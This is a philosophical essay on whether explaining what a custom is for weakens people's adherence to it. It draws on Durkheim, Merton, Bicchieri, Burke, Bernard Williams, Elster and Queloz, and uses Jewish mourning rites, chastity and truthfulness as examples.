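# Whether explaining what a custom is for undermines the custom

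## What does it mean to explain a custom's function, and why might that weaken it?

Many customs have benefits that the people who follow them do not have in mind. Some of the sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers who study these benefits have worried that their own work could weaken the customs, because people who learn what a custom does may follow it less faithfully and so lose the benefit. Others expect people to hold on to a practice more firmly once they can see the good in it. The dispute covers customs as different as table manners and truthfulness.

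During shiva, a Jewish family stays at home for seven days after a burial and receives visitors. Jewish tradition counts comforting the mourners as a religious duty, but some of the reasons it gives for its rites concern the dead. *With the Pandemic Still Raging, I am Blessed to Do My Part*, a study of Jewish liturgy in Israel and the United States, describes burial rites that centre on respect for the dead and the spirit's passage to the afterlife. In *Perceptions of child death in Jigawa State, Nigeria*, villagers likewise told researchers that visitors should pray for the dead child's eternal rest, and some took part in mourning in the hope of a reward from God. A bereaved woman in *The Role of Spirituality during Suicide Bereavement* insisted on the best hall available so that the dead man "would truly be respected".

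An observer is more likely to talk about the group. In *The Elementary Forms of the Religious Life*, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that the funeral rites of Aboriginal Australians went on for months because a death changes the condition of the whole group, which needs a long time to recover. The American sociologist Robert Merton (1957) added in *Manifest and Latent Functions* that ceremonies maintain a group's sense of unity by periodically bringing its scattered members together. On an account like this, shiva fills the house with company in the worst week and shows the family that it still belongs to the group.

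A custom here is a way of acting that members of a community share, learn from one another and expect of one another. The participants' reasons are those they would give for following it. Its function is a useful effect that helps to explain why the custom persists, whether or not anyone intends that effect. Merton argued for separating motive from function because they vary independently. His example was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremonies do not produce rain, and an observer who considers only that will call them superstition, but they may still hold the Hopi together. Participants sometimes see the function clearly. The Nigerian villagers who spoke of prayer and divine reward also described neighbours bringing food.

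### What a functional explanation claims

People often use "function" loosely for any good effect. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, by the sociologists Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), separates two uses of the word. A knife can tighten a screw, but nobody makes knives for that purpose, so this use doesn't explain why knives exist. To say that a thing exists because of what it does, one has to point to a history in which that effect led people to keep or copy it. A functional explanation of shiva therefore claims that visitors comfort the bereaved and that Jewish communities kept the custom partly for that reason.

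A claim of intermediate strength is that a practice is resilient, meaning that if people drifted away from it, they would feel the loss and be pushed back to it. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz's *Revealing Social Functions through Pragmatic Genealogies* points out that a practice may be resilient whatever its past, even if a mad king imposed it on a whim. Claiming that such pressures preserved the practice in the past requires historical evidence, which most armchair explanations of customs lack.

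Explaining why a custom persists doesn't justify it either. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, notes that some norms help one group to shut out another and keep resources for itself. Such an explanation can be true without giving the excluded group any reason to respect the norm. If hearing it weakens their commitment, that is a good result. Weakening a custom by explaining it is a concern only when the custom's benefits are worth keeping.

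Some explanations of a custom sound right but may be false. *Articulations of ‘Funeral’ in Swedish Newspapers During the Covid-19 Pandemic* reports that priests, therapists and funeral directors told readers during the pandemic how much ritual matters to people in grief, and that a psychologist explained that seeing the body helps them grasp that the person is dead. Burrell and Selman (2020), in *How do Funeral Practices Impact Bereaved Relatives' Mental Health, Grief and Bereavement?*, looked for evidence of such benefits. Five observational studies found that taking part in a funeral helped, and six did not. Mitima-Verloop, Mooren and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Mourning*, surveyed 232 people who had lost someone shortly before or during the pandemic, and scored them on 18 signs of prolonged grief, a lasting and disabling form of mourning. Whether people had performed grief rituals,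 alone or in company, was unrelated to their scores. People who found the funeral comforting had fewer symptoms, but those who attended it had more, perhaps because the people closest to the dead are the most likely to go.

A single survey cannot establish cause and effect here, and symptom scores don't measure whether mourning restores the group, as Durkheim proposed. But a rabbi who recommended shiva as protection against prolonged grief would have only weak evidence, and a congregation that accepted this reason would be basing an old custom on a claim that the next study might refute.

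### Two problems a custom can solve

How much an explanation matters should depend on the kind of problem the custom solves. In a coordination problem, everyone wants to do what the others do. Drivers, for example, need to keep to the same side of the road, but it doesn't matter which side. A driver who learns that the rule rests only on what other drivers do still has every reason to follow it. Explaining such a custom doesn't weaken it, because each person's interest is the same as the community's.

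In a free-rider problem, each person gains by not contributing, though everyone is better off if all contribute. For example, someone who dodges taxes still uses the roads. Bicchieri points out that if knowing the benefits of cooperation were reason enough to cooperate, there would be no free riders. So people who understand exactly what a norm does for society can still have a motive to break it.

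The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes Bicchieri's account of how a norm gets people to overcome that motive. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst.

| What the two people do | Ranking without a norm | Ranking with a norm that each expects the other to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Second-best for each | Best for each |
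| One defects, the other cooperates | Best for the defector, worst for the cooperator | Third-best for the defector, worst for the cooperator |
| Both defect | Third-best for each | Second-best for each |

Without the norm, each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with their third-best outcome. With the norm in place, cooperating is the better reply to someone who cooperates, so the norm turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. This change depends on people believing that enough others follow the norm (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). If people lose either belief, they are tempted to defect again.

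Shiva involves both problems to some degree. Its fixed length coordinates people, since everyone knows when to come. The visits are open to free riding because each one takes an evening and the family will hardly miss one caller.

### How explanation can weaken a custom

Refuting a belief that a custom rests on is the most obvious way to weaken it. People who accept Merton's account of the Hopi ceremonies have usually already accepted that the ceremonies bring no rain, and a Hopi who came to agree might see little point in continuing them. But identifying a custom's function does not by itself refute any belief. Shiva can both comfort the living and honour the dead, and a believer may hold that God commanded it for both reasons. The explanation becomes a threat when someone presents the function as the custom's only real purpose. Bernard Williams, the British moral philosopher, went further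 and argued that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge.

An explanation can also weaken a custom without refuting any belief behind it, by replacing a stronger motive with a weaker one. A man who used to visit mourners because he owed it to the dead now thinks of the visit as a contribution to community spirit, and on a wet evening he may not care enough about that to go. Queloz finds the same structure in Williams's account of truthfulness. A community needs members who take care to get the facts right and share them honestly, even when they gain nothing by it. Members who valued accuracy and sincerity only for their usefulness would abandon them whenever they stopped being useful, so these virtues serve the community only if people value them for their own sake. Queloz calls this self-effacing functionality. The political theorist Jon Elster described a related group of benefits, which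 people can't get by aiming at them directly.

Someone who knows the purpose of a rule can also work out when breaking it would do no harm. If visits to a mourning family are for company, and the house is full on Tuesday, a caller can skip Tuesday. If the week of mourning is for recovery, a mourner who feels recovered on the fifth day can return to work. Each exception is reasonable and may harm nobody on its own. But if every caller skips Tuesday for this reason, the house is empty, and if every family chooses its own mourning period, nobody knows when to call.

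The effect on what people expect of others may be larger than any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary honest town where a large band of thieves settles. In time the townspeople stop expecting honesty and see no reason to be honest themselves, though nobody has argued against it. A public explanation could weaken a custom in the same way without persuading anyone, if each hearer thinks it has persuaded the others. People do misjudge each other like this. When researchers asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple, all of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. On Bicchieri's reading of social psychology, what people think their group approves of predicts their behaviour well, whereas what they privately think is right predicts it rather poorly, even in matters of honesty. If that holds for mourning, a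 book that weakens a reader's private convictions may change little while the neighbours still expect a visit. Bicchieri makes an exception for moral norms, such as the one against gratuitous harm, which people follow whatever others do.

Finally, explanation can turn a habit into a choice. Bicchieri argues that most people follow norms by default, recognising a familiar situation and acting without deliberation until the burden of conforming becomes too obvious to ignore. Telling them what a custom achieves invites them to weigh that against its drawbacks, which they hadn't done before, and they may conclude that the drawbacks are greater. This can happen even when the explanation is true and meant to defend the custom.

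### How explanation can strengthen it

Some of the same features also work in the custom's favour. Habit no longer sustains a practice for people who already doubt it, and a good account of its function may be the only thing that answers their doubt. Losing a custom can also show people its value. In *A qualitative study on the impact of death during COVID-19*, Portuguese mourners whom the pandemic had kept from their usual rites came to recognise how much those rites had helped them express grief and feel the community around them.

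Knowing a custom's function also guides people in cases that its makers never considered. *Everything Seems So Illogical*, a study of Israeli families whose relatives have gone missing, describes how they borrow from shiva even though it presupposes a death. Varda Minivitzky, whose son Daniel disappeared in 2014, compared the first week of the search to shiva, because people came to sit with her and she told stories about him "over and over again". A rule concerned only with honouring the dead would not have helped her. The survey by Mitima-Verloop and colleagues found adaptation on a larger scale, with people bereaved during the pandemic more likely than those bereaved earlier to report finding helpful substitutes for the usual rituals. People adapt a custom using the same knowledge that lets them find harmless exceptions to it, so it is hard to have one without the other.

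Explaining what a custom is for can also win it defenders, including some who do not share the participants' reasons. Queloz argues that learning which needs a practice meets gives people grounds to protect it. An atheist employer who sees how a week of mourning helps a family can support leave for it without holding any view about the soul. Such allies might not keep the custom themselves.

### Burke on prejudice

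Edmund Burke, the Irish-born politician and writer, gave an early and famous statement of this worry in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He defended what he called prejudice, which Garnett (2018), in *Edmund Burke (1729–97)*, describes as a compound of intuition, folk memory and personal experience. Burke thought that each person's private stock of reason is small, so people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over ages. He also thought that prejudice lets people decide without hesitating and "renders a man's virtue his habit". In his view, the revolutionaries, with their new light and reason, were tearing off "the decent drapery of life", a phrase quoted in Great Thinkers' *Introduction to the Work of Burke* as part of its account of his case against abstract reform.

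Burke did not object to looking for a custom's function. He praised thinkers who search common prejudices for their "latent wisdom", and remarked that they seldom fail to find it. He advised keeping the prejudice together with its reason, because the reason alone gives people no motive to act on it and no affection to make it last. This psychological claim is plausible. His remark about seldom failing is less reassuring after the funeral studies, since an investigator who nearly always finds hidden wisdom is probably not testing for it. On Garnett's reading, Burke trusted a qualified elite to examine established practices and feared what would happen if ordinary people began to speculate for themselves. Henry Sidgwick later defended this division, with reservations, on utilitarian grounds.

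Thomas Paine replied to Burke in *The Rights of Man* (1791) that people are attached to a thing because they believe it is right, and that once they see it is not, "the prejudice will be gone". He wanted reasoned opinion to replace it. This reply covers only customs that rest on a mistake. Burke's harder case is a custom that proves justified when examined, where people know and accept the reason for it but act on that reason less reliably than they acted on habit. His evidence for this was mostly the French Revolution, and Garnett thinks he exaggerated the influence of ideas on the revolutionaries. On Garnett's account, well-meant attempts at limited reform helped to set off the upheaval by releasing pent-up demands for much larger changes.

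## Can reflection destroy ethical knowledge?

Burke feared that people who know the reason for a custom act on it less reliably. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams (1985) made the stranger claim that people can lose knowledge by thinking about their way of life, even if they think clearly and nobody shows them that they were wrong. Socrates would have called this impossible because he held that unreflective beliefs are not knowledge, so there is no knowledge for reflection to destroy.

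Williams used "reflection" to mean standing back from the practices of one's own society and asking whether they are a good way to live. Someone who has just heard what a custom is for is already close to asking that question.

### Knowledge in an unreflective society

Williams starts from what he called thick ethical concepts, such as coward, lie, brutality and gratitude, which describe conduct and also give people a reason for or against it. The Oxford philosopher A. W. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, uses the example of infidelity. To accuse a man of infidelity is to criticise him, but the accusation is false if he has not broken an agreement. Williams called such concepts both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". Thin concepts such as right and good also guide action, but they convey almost nothing about what the person did.

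Calling someone a coward both describes how he reacts to danger and expresses disapproval. If these were separate parts of the concept, anyone could drop the disapproval and keep a factual word for exactly the same people. Williams doubted that such a word would always be available, because people extend a concept to new cases by relying on the concern behind it, and someone with no feeling for that concern could not tell which cases belong. An outsider can learn to predict how the locals will use their word without sharing their values, but he has to imagine caring about what they care about. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, makes the point with cruelty, whose instances would seem unrelated to anyone who lacked the concern behind the concept.

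Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society to find out whether judgments of this kind can be knowledge. Its members all use the same thick concepts and hardly ever reflect on them. He knew that real traditional societies question themselves, but left this out to isolate its effect. On the account of knowledge he adopts, a person knows something if she believes it and her belief is true, and not merely by luck. Someone who sees that a die has landed on six knows it, because she would have seen a four if it had landed on four. The hypertraditional people's judgments can also depend on the facts in this way. If one of them calls a boy a coward and then learns that the boy stayed behind to guard the children, he will take it back. So they have knowledge, if what they say with these concepts can be true.

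One reason to doubt that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge is that an outsider who does not share a concept will not use it to make claims of his own, and it seems odd to call a statement true but refuse to make it. Williams answers with an example from school slang. Suppose pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds" and only pupils may use the name. A visitor cannot properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can report that a pupil said so and add that the pupil was right. An outsider is in a similar position with another culture's thick concepts, except that he has no word of his own for the same things.

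A more serious doubt is that a whole way of talking may rest on a mistake. Someone who says that a spell killed the cattle makes a causal claim. If spells do nothing, nobody ever knew such a thing, however carefully people followed the local rules for saying it. For Williams, whether ethical judgments carry a similar risk depends on which of two models we use. On the objectivist model, the hypertraditional people are trying to discover the truth about values, as people everywhere are, so their judgments imply that these are the right concepts to judge by. On the non-objectivist model, their judgments belong to a way of living they have come to inhabit, and imply no answer to a question they have never asked. Surprisingly, they have ethical knowledge only on the non-objectivist model. On the objectivist model they almost certainly lack it, because their judgments have implications that would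 not survive examination.

### How the knowledge is lost

Suppose members of this society begin to ask whether theirs is a good way to live compared with others. An explanation of how they came to judge as they do will not answer that question. Williams contrasts this with colour vision. Science can explain why people see grass as green, and this explanation also supports what they say about grass, because it shows that colour vision is a reliable way of getting around the physical world. A social scientist can show that a set of ethical concepts helps people get around a particular social world. But there are many social worlds, and people who have begun to reflect want to know whether theirs is the one to live in.

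They have to discuss this in general terms such as right and good, and the facts do not guide the use of these terms as they guide the use of thick concepts. Williams saw no prospect of ethical knowledge at this level, except perhaps one very general truth about what kind of life is best. So when reflection drives a thick concept out of use, people lose knowledge and gain none of the same kind. They can no longer form beliefs of that sort, because they can no longer use the concept. Their old beliefs have not become false, and nobody has discovered that those beliefs were never knowledge. They now see their earlier judgments as the outsider saw them, as knowledge that they do not share.

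Williams's own example was chastity. In a later reply to his critics, which Moore quotes, he said that modern societies had come to give up the concept, "lose hold on it, or simply drift away from it". In a village where everyone uses the word, people largely agree about who is chaste, but they can be wrong. Neighbours who think a woman unchaste because a man leaves her house at dawn will withdraw the charge when they learn he is her brother. What they know about her guides how they speak of her and whom they encourage to marry her.

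In the commentary to the 2006 edition of Williams's book, Moore considers how to explain this agreement. Chemists agree about oxygen because of what they have discovered about it, and an explanation of their agreement can use the concept of oxygen. An explanation of why the villagers agree about chastity also has to cover why they judge people by chastity at all. That explanation must come from outside their social world, so it cannot use the concept of chastity.

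Suppose the villagers' grandchildren move to a city, meet decent people who never use the concept of chastity, and read histories of marriage. Nobody proves to them that the woman was unchaste. They can work out what their grandparents would have said about her and see that, given the concept, it was correct. But they would not seriously call a friend chaste, or think less of one who wasn't. Thomas reports that Williams liked to cite Oscar Wilde's remark that "blasphemy" was not a word of his, and "chaste" has become that sort of word for the grandchildren.

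The example of chastity shows that ethical knowledge can disappear, but it is less clear how much of the loss was due to reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), people lose this kind of knowledge when they lose the concept and its social context, and a social context can change without anyone reflecting. A society may drift away from chastity because of contraception, wages for women or cheap lodgings.

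### The juggler and the villager

Everyone accepts that thinking can interfere with a skill. Moore mentions a juggler who reflects on what he is doing and no longer knows how to proceed, and Williams mentions a bicyclist and a tightrope walker. The juggler usually recovers once he stops thinking about the throw, and another juggler might think about it and carry on. An observer who studies his technique may even help him improve it. Nothing he learns about the throw suggests he should stop juggling, whereas someone who thinks about chastity may well conclude that people should judge one another differently.

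People can also lose knowledge of a fact in this way. Moore imagines a flustered examinee who knows that the answer is "Early Gothic" until she starts wondering why she is about to write it down. She may get her knowledge back by calming down and thinking again. The villagers' grandchildren cannot recover theirs that way, because the more clearly they keep in mind why they gave up the concept, the harder it is to take it up again.

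They lack what Williams called confidence. This is mainly a social condition, which depends on upbringing, institutions and public discussion. Rational argument can affect it, but philosophers cannot tell a society how to produce it. Many people suppose instead that ethical conviction has to be a kind of certainty, but telling people to be certain doesn't help if they cannot agree on what to be certain about. Others suppose that it has to be a decision, but someone may not know what to decide. A conviction also has to come to a person, and she can hardly hold it if she thinks she simply picked it.

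Williams rejected the conclusion a conservative might draw from this, that people should be kept from asking questions. He thought confidence was one good among others and could require giving up too much. Suppressing reflection to save traditional knowledge was, for him, like a mother killing her children to regain the life they had disrupted. He also denied that it is always best to have ethical knowledge. People who lose it may learn a good deal about history and human nature and come to understand their own ethical life better.

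The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott had been more favourable to habit. In his essay "The Tower of Babel" (1948), he contrasted morality as a habit of feeling and conduct, which people pick up much as they do their first language, with morality as the conscious pursuit of ideals. Actual moralities mix the two, but Oakeshott thought that a society is in trouble when the pursuit of ideals dominates, because people who are sure how to think about their ideals become unsure how to act. This is closer to the juggler's problem than to the loss of chastity, because people could hesitate in this way while keeping all their moral concepts, whereas people who have given up the concept of chastity may act without hesitation on the concepts that remain.

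### Was it ever knowledge?

Some philosophers who accept much of this picture think that "destroying knowledge" is the wrong name for it. They suggest that the grandchildren may have discovered that nobody ever knew who was chaste, because there was nothing to know. Williams agrees that this is true of magic. For chastity, it depends on whether calling a woman chaste implies that chastity deserves the importance the village gives it. He admits that the example alone cannot settle this, and his conclusion is conditional on unreflective people being able to have ethical knowledge.

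Moore defends him by separating a concept from the beliefs that give people a point in using it. Reflection can show that those beliefs are false, but a concept is neither true nor false, and people may have used it to say true things. Physical space turned out not to be Euclidean, so Euclid's concepts were unsuited to describing it, though people had used them that way for centuries. It was still true that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to two right angles, and people knew it. Moore grants that the comparison is limited, since anyone can go on using Euclid's concepts for pure theory, while a person who uses a thick concept takes on practical commitments. The defence works best where the false belief gave people a reason to use the concept but was not part of what they said with it. If the villagers meant by "unchaste" that a woman had a real stain on her soul, the false belief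 was part of what they said, so what they said was not knowledge.

Other critics think that the knowledge survives, because fact and value can be separated. Pryor (2009), in *Thick Concepts, Reflection, and the Loss of Ethical Knowledge*, names R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn as the main defenders of this position. If they are right, the grandchildren have given up an attitude but can still know the facts, such as who slept with whom. Moore concedes that Williams's thesis would then be a needlessly paradoxical way of saying something harmless. John McDowell, whom Moore also lists among the dissenters, agreed with Williams on this point. As Thomas explains, McDowell and David Wiggins both argued that nobody can separate fact from value in this way.

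Chastity is an awkward case for them, because much of the description does seem to be separable from the judgment. A historian could list the acts that the village condemned. But the list would not cover new cases, such as a widow's friendship with her lodger, and only someone who grasps what the village cared about could say whether they belong on it. This is a good reply, though it makes the loss smaller than it first sounded, because the grandchildren keep most of the plain facts and lose the judgments that the villagers based on them.

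The school slang does not help here, because anyone can say where Robertson is in ordinary words. Moore makes this criticism himself, citing Warren Quinn's *Reflection and the loss of moral knowledge* (1987), and compares the case to tense. In 1960 people knew something they could express by saying that no one had ever walked on the moon. Nobody can know that today, though nobody ever refuted it. We can now say that no one had walked on the moon before 1969, but people in 1960 were not referring to 1969, so it is doubtful that this sentence captures what they knew. They spoke from a point in time that has passed, just as the villagers spoke from an ethical outlook that their grandchildren have left. Moore notes, however, that someone today can still form the old judgment about the moon, though it would be false, while the grandchildren cannot sincerely form the old judgment about chastity.

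Moore draws a further objection from Williams's own book on Descartes (1978), where Williams argued that knowledge is of "what is there anyway". If two people both have knowledge but make judgments that nobody can combine, there must be a coherent account of how their judgments relate to one world. Giving that account requires standing back from both sets of judgments, which is reflection. Moore concludes that reflection cannot destroy knowledge, because knowledge has to withstand the reflection that establishes it as knowledge.

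Williams could reply that ethical knowledge is not quite what it seems to be. Moore thinks this would weaken either Williams's case for calling it knowledge or his argument about Descartes. Moore prefers to distinguish acknowledging someone's knowledge from sharing it. An anthropologist can learn enough about a village to see that its judgments are knowledge without making such judgments herself, much as one can mention a word without using it. This answers the objection if she can show that the villagers' judgments are true, but showing only that they agree with one another and follow their own rules does not establish that they know anything.

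Hilary Putnam, another dissenter, attacked Williams's account of science in *Renewing Philosophy* (1992). Williams thought that scientists could hope to converge on an "absolute conception" of the world, one as independent as possible of any particular point of view, and that ethics offered no such hope. Without that contrast, it is harder to say why reflection should unsettle ethical beliefs in particular. J. E. J. Altham criticised Williams's appeal to confidence. Thomas, who defends the idea of moral knowledge, questions Williams's picture of reflection. Societies change their concepts piecemeal, and he asks why a group should ever have to justify its whole outlook from outside it.

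Some thick concepts may also be common to all societies, in which case reflecting on the alternatives would not threaten them. When hooligans set fire to a cat, Wiggins held, there is nothing else to think but that they were cruel. According to Thomas, Williams replied that this is true for anyone who already uses the concept, but that nothing in the situation can make other people adopt it. Williams also said that nobody had a theory of a shared core of concepts, and that it was bluff to pretend otherwise. Thomas regards the dispute as unsettled and says that defenders of moral knowledge will return the Scottish verdict of "not proven". Still, the concept of cruelty has survived modern reflection much better than that of chastity, and an argument that reflection can destroy knowledge does not explain the difference.

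### Why the loss should last

Nobody can recover the old knowledge about the moon, because time does not run backwards. It is much less obvious why people cannot return to an ethical concept they have given up, and Moore is more sceptical about this part of the doctrine. He imagines people who use a concept to draw a distinction they believe is genetic, and who abandon the concept when they discover there is no such genetic difference. As long as they remember why they gave it up, the distinction will seem arbitrary to them, and they cannot draw it again with any confidence.

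Moore leaves open whether the obstacle is psychological, social or something stricter. He compares the case with Cartesian doubt. A man who knows that there is a table in front of him may start to demand a justification he cannot get, and perhaps nothing he feels while still demanding it would count as confidence. Moore thinks it would not be absurd to say the same about abandoned ethical concepts, but he does not show that it is true.

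Williams gave a more historical reason. He wrote that attempts to return to past forms of life often produce results that are "ludicrous on a small scale and hideous on a larger one". If there were ever contented hierarchies, their charm depended on their members not understanding them, and anyone who wanted to recreate them would have to stop people from raising questions they can now raise. This argument is strong for hierarchies that rested on myths, but less convincing for people who dropped a concept only because they met others who lived without it. Those people might get to know both ways of life and decide that their grandparents' was better.

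### Which explanations do the damage

In Moore's genetic example, people learn that a belief the concept needed to have a point is false. Williams describes another damaging kind of discovery, that people accepted an arrangement's justification only because of the power it was supposed to justify. Suppose a historian showed that women in the village had prized chastity only because husbands, who wanted to be sure of their heirs, had the power to punish unchaste women. The historian would have identified a function, but the women's ethical reason to drop the concept would be the coercion.

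Someone can learn a custom's function without learning anything of this kind. Pryor argues that groups develop thick concepts because they have an interest in how their members treat one another, and that nobody fully understands such a concept without knowing why the group picked out the trait it describes. On this account, a person who learns what gratitude does for a community may come to understand gratitude better. A daughter who hears that shiva comforts families can still judge that returning to work on the third day would disrespect her father.

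Pryor sees more danger in asking whether a concept is the best one for regulating social life. People cannot answer yes without assuming what they are trying to show, and noticing this can erode their confidence. Explanations of function tend to raise that question, since anything people value for its use invites comparison with other ways of getting the same benefit. But people can ask it without giving up the concept, and Williams expected some thick concepts to survive. He hoped ethical practices could become transparent to the people who live by them. In his last years he explained truthfulness by what it does for a society, intending the explanation to vindicate it.

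## Which customs work only if people do not follow them for their benefits?

Williams thought that people could learn what truthfulness does for them and go on being truthful. Some other benefits are lost when people try to get them. An insomniac who concentrates on falling asleep stays awake, and if a custom works the same way, people who start following it for its benefits will lose them. But the insomniac may know the benefits of sleep and still fall asleep when she is thinking about something else, because trying to sleep is what keeps her awake. Likewise, explaining a custom's benefits does this kind of harm only if people then start following the custom to get them.

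### Benefits that people cannot aim at

Elster introduced the idea of an essential by-product in a 1981 article, *States that are essentially by-products*, and developed it in a chapter of the same name in his *Sour Grapes* (1983). An essential by-product is a mental or social state that can arise only from actions people take for some other end, because trying to produce it prevents it. Spontaneity is one of his examples.

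In a preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton explains that trying can fail for different reasons. The novelist Stendhal wanted to be natural, but trying to be natural is itself unnatural, so the obstacle is conceptual. With sleep the obstacle is only causal. People might have been able to fall asleep by trying, but for most of them trying happens to make things worse. Relaxing and being modest are harder to classify.

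For most customs, aiming at the benefit is probably more like trying to sleep, which can keep a person awake, than like trying to be spontaneous, which is a contradiction. Villagers can hold feasts in order to become close without contradiction, though the feasts may feel forced. Whether aiming at the benefit spoils it is therefore a question of fact, and the answer can vary from one custom to another. People may also be able to pursue a benefit indirectly, as an insomniac does when she turns off the light because she can't make herself sleep.

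Elster describes two mistakes about these states. The moral fallacy of by-products is trying to bring about such a state because it would be useful or desirable. He mentions a man who wants to be well known as an anonymous donor, and a writer who hopes posterity will admire the unrivalled sincerity of his diary. The intellectual fallacy is explaining such a state as the result of somebody's plan, when its existence is a sign that nobody planned it. If mourners feel close to one another only because they are all thinking about the dead, a historian would commit this fallacy by concluding that the village's founders devised funerals to bring people together.

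Elster's definition concerns what people attempt and does not limit what they may know. A donor can know that anonymous giving is admirable and still give anonymously. But Elster sometimes went further than his definition. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville had said that juries certainly educate the jurors, whether or not they help the people in the case. Elster commented that the jurors would lose this benefit if they thought their civic education was the main purpose of the trial.

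The political philosopher Brian Barry, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, agreed that essential by-products exist. A person who does a good deed only to enjoy a glow of self-approval will not get the glow. But Barry thought it "just false" that knowing what we are up to spoils the effect. Elster had doubted that anyone self-centred enough to visit Calcutta in order to feel his duty to humanity could be moved by what he saw there. Barry replied that people manage their feelings this way all the time, by seeking out or avoiding upsetting experiences. Jurors must take the verdict seriously to learn anything, but Barry thought they could do so while believing that the main reason to take it seriously is what they will learn.

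Barry is right that this is possible, but it is less certain to work for a whole jury system. On the last afternoon of a dull fraud trial, a juror who is there for her education may feel that she has already learned what she came to learn, and she has less reason than the others to go through the accounts again. A juror who has heard that jury service makes people better citizens, but who thinks the trial is about whether the defendant is guilty, would not be tempted to skip the accounts for that reason.

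Elster returned to the example in *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries*, where he wrote that nobody could use Tocqueville's remark publicly to defend the jury system, even if it was correct. A defendant facing prison would be entitled to object if the court treated teaching civics as the purpose of his trial. But the court could mention it as a welcome side effect without offending anyone.

### Why truthfulness needs people who value it for itself

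*Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (Queloz 2018) reconstructs the account of truthfulness that Williams gave in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). The argument begins with an imaginary small society whose members share a language but have no writing. Williams called this the State of Nature and meant it as a model, not a picture of early humans.

Members of a group need to know about the dangers and opportunities around them, but nobody can be everywhere. A woman at the river sees a flood before the people on the hill do. So they pool their information, and for this they need one another to be accurate and sincere.

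Accuracy has some benefit for the person who practices it, since a hunter who deceives himself about where the deer are will go hungry. Sincerity mostly benefits other people. A hunter who has found the deer gains by keeping quiet, and he can still hear from others about dangers such as a flood. If everyone reasoned as he does, people would stop sharing information. Concern for the common good would not fully solve the problem, because listeners could not tell when a speaker thought a lie more useful and would have to discount everything she said. Shared information is much safer with people who refuse to lie because they find lying shameful, whom Williams described as "bloody-minded rather than benefit-minded".

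Nobody can come to value truthfulness for its own sake simply by seeing that it would be useful to do so. People also need other values and emotions that let them make sense of caring about the truth. The ancient Greeks connected truthfulness with honour and shame, and later societies connected it with equality, self-respect and freedom from manipulation. Williams held that something is valuable for its own sake if people need to value it that way to meet basic human needs and can make sense of doing so. On this view they are not pretending, because there is no further fact about its value for them to be wrong about.

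Queloz acknowledges that the argument gives a habitual liar no reason to stop, because the liar can accept that the pool would collapse if everybody lied and point out that not everybody does. The argument can only strengthen the confidence of people who already care about the truth to some degree. Queloz also acknowledges that it doesn't prove every society needs such people, because a society that systematically paid its members to be truthful might in principle get the same result.

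### Four conditions

Queloz generalises from this case. A practice has self-effacing functionality if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How truthfulness meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The practice makes a useful difference to the lives of those who engage in it | People can rely on what others tell them |
| Autonomy | Their motives do not depend on the practice being useful | They are ashamed to lie even when a lie would pay |
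| Dependence | The practice would fail if all their motives depended on its usefulness | Free riders would ruin the pool of information |
| Explanatory connection | People have independent motives because the practice would otherwise fail | People came to value honesty for itself because calculated honesty was too unreliable |

Many useful practices meet only some of these conditions. People eat sweet fruit because they like it, and the liking may well exist because fruit is good for them. But if they stopped liking fruit, they could still eat it for their health, so the practice does not depend on the liking. A religious movement might also take over a practice that people adopted because it was useful and give it a sacred meaning. If the practice would have worked just as well without that meaning, it is only by accident that people no longer see its function.

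Dependence is the condition that matters most when someone explains a custom, because it determines what happens if the other motives disappear. Shiva seems to meet it only in part. A neighbour who visits to comfort the family can comfort them, and people with no religion bring food to the bereaved. But visitors who come only for the family's benefit will skip some evenings, and those who come out of duty will come on those evenings. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Queloz quotes, thinks the full pattern is common in ethics and mentions promise-keeping, property rights and the rule of law. David Hume made a similar claim about property in the eighteenth century.

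The explanatory connection is the hardest condition to establish. The State of Nature can show that calculated honesty would be unreliable, but historical evidence is needed to show that this is why the Greeks, or anyone else, came to despise liars.

The four conditions require only that people also have other motives, not that they be ignorant of the function, and Queloz concludes that learning the function need not weaken such a practice. He contrasts it with the practices that critics of ideology study, which people cannot wholeheartedly continue once they understand them. A peasant who obeys his lord as God's deputy will find it hard to keep obeying on that basis if he learns that the lords spread this belief to keep the peasants quiet, but a truthful person who learns that truthfulness lets people share information has learned nothing that discredits it.

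### Can people value a thing for itself and know its use?

The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing Williams's book in 2003, objected that showing what a virtue is for can only give it instrumental value. He suspected that Williams, a lifelong opponent of utilitarianism, had become a utilitarian without admitting it. An indirect utilitarian holds that people should treat truthfulness as good in itself because they will all be better off if they do. Williams had argued that people cannot keep holding this position once they think it through, because they would have to believe both that truthfulness is good in itself and that it is good only for its effects.

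Queloz replies that Williams never needed the word "only", since many things are valuable both in themselves and for what they bring. Williams was explaining why people value truthfulness as they do, and his explanation leaves their justification for telling the truth unchanged. McGinn also thought that the story about the State of Nature is redundant once we know the function of truthfulness, but the story shows why a community that was honest only for the benefits would not get them. Someone who says that people tell the truth because it is useful has misdescribed their motives, and if they believed him and changed their motives to match, truthfulness would become less useful.

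Martin Hartmann and Martin Saar (2004) questioned whether anyone can be aware of a value's intrinsic and instrumental qualities at the same time. Queloz answers that the two qualities belong to different things. People value truthfulness for its own sake, and the fact that they value it is useful. A mother can likewise love her son for his own sake while knowing that children do better when their mothers love them.

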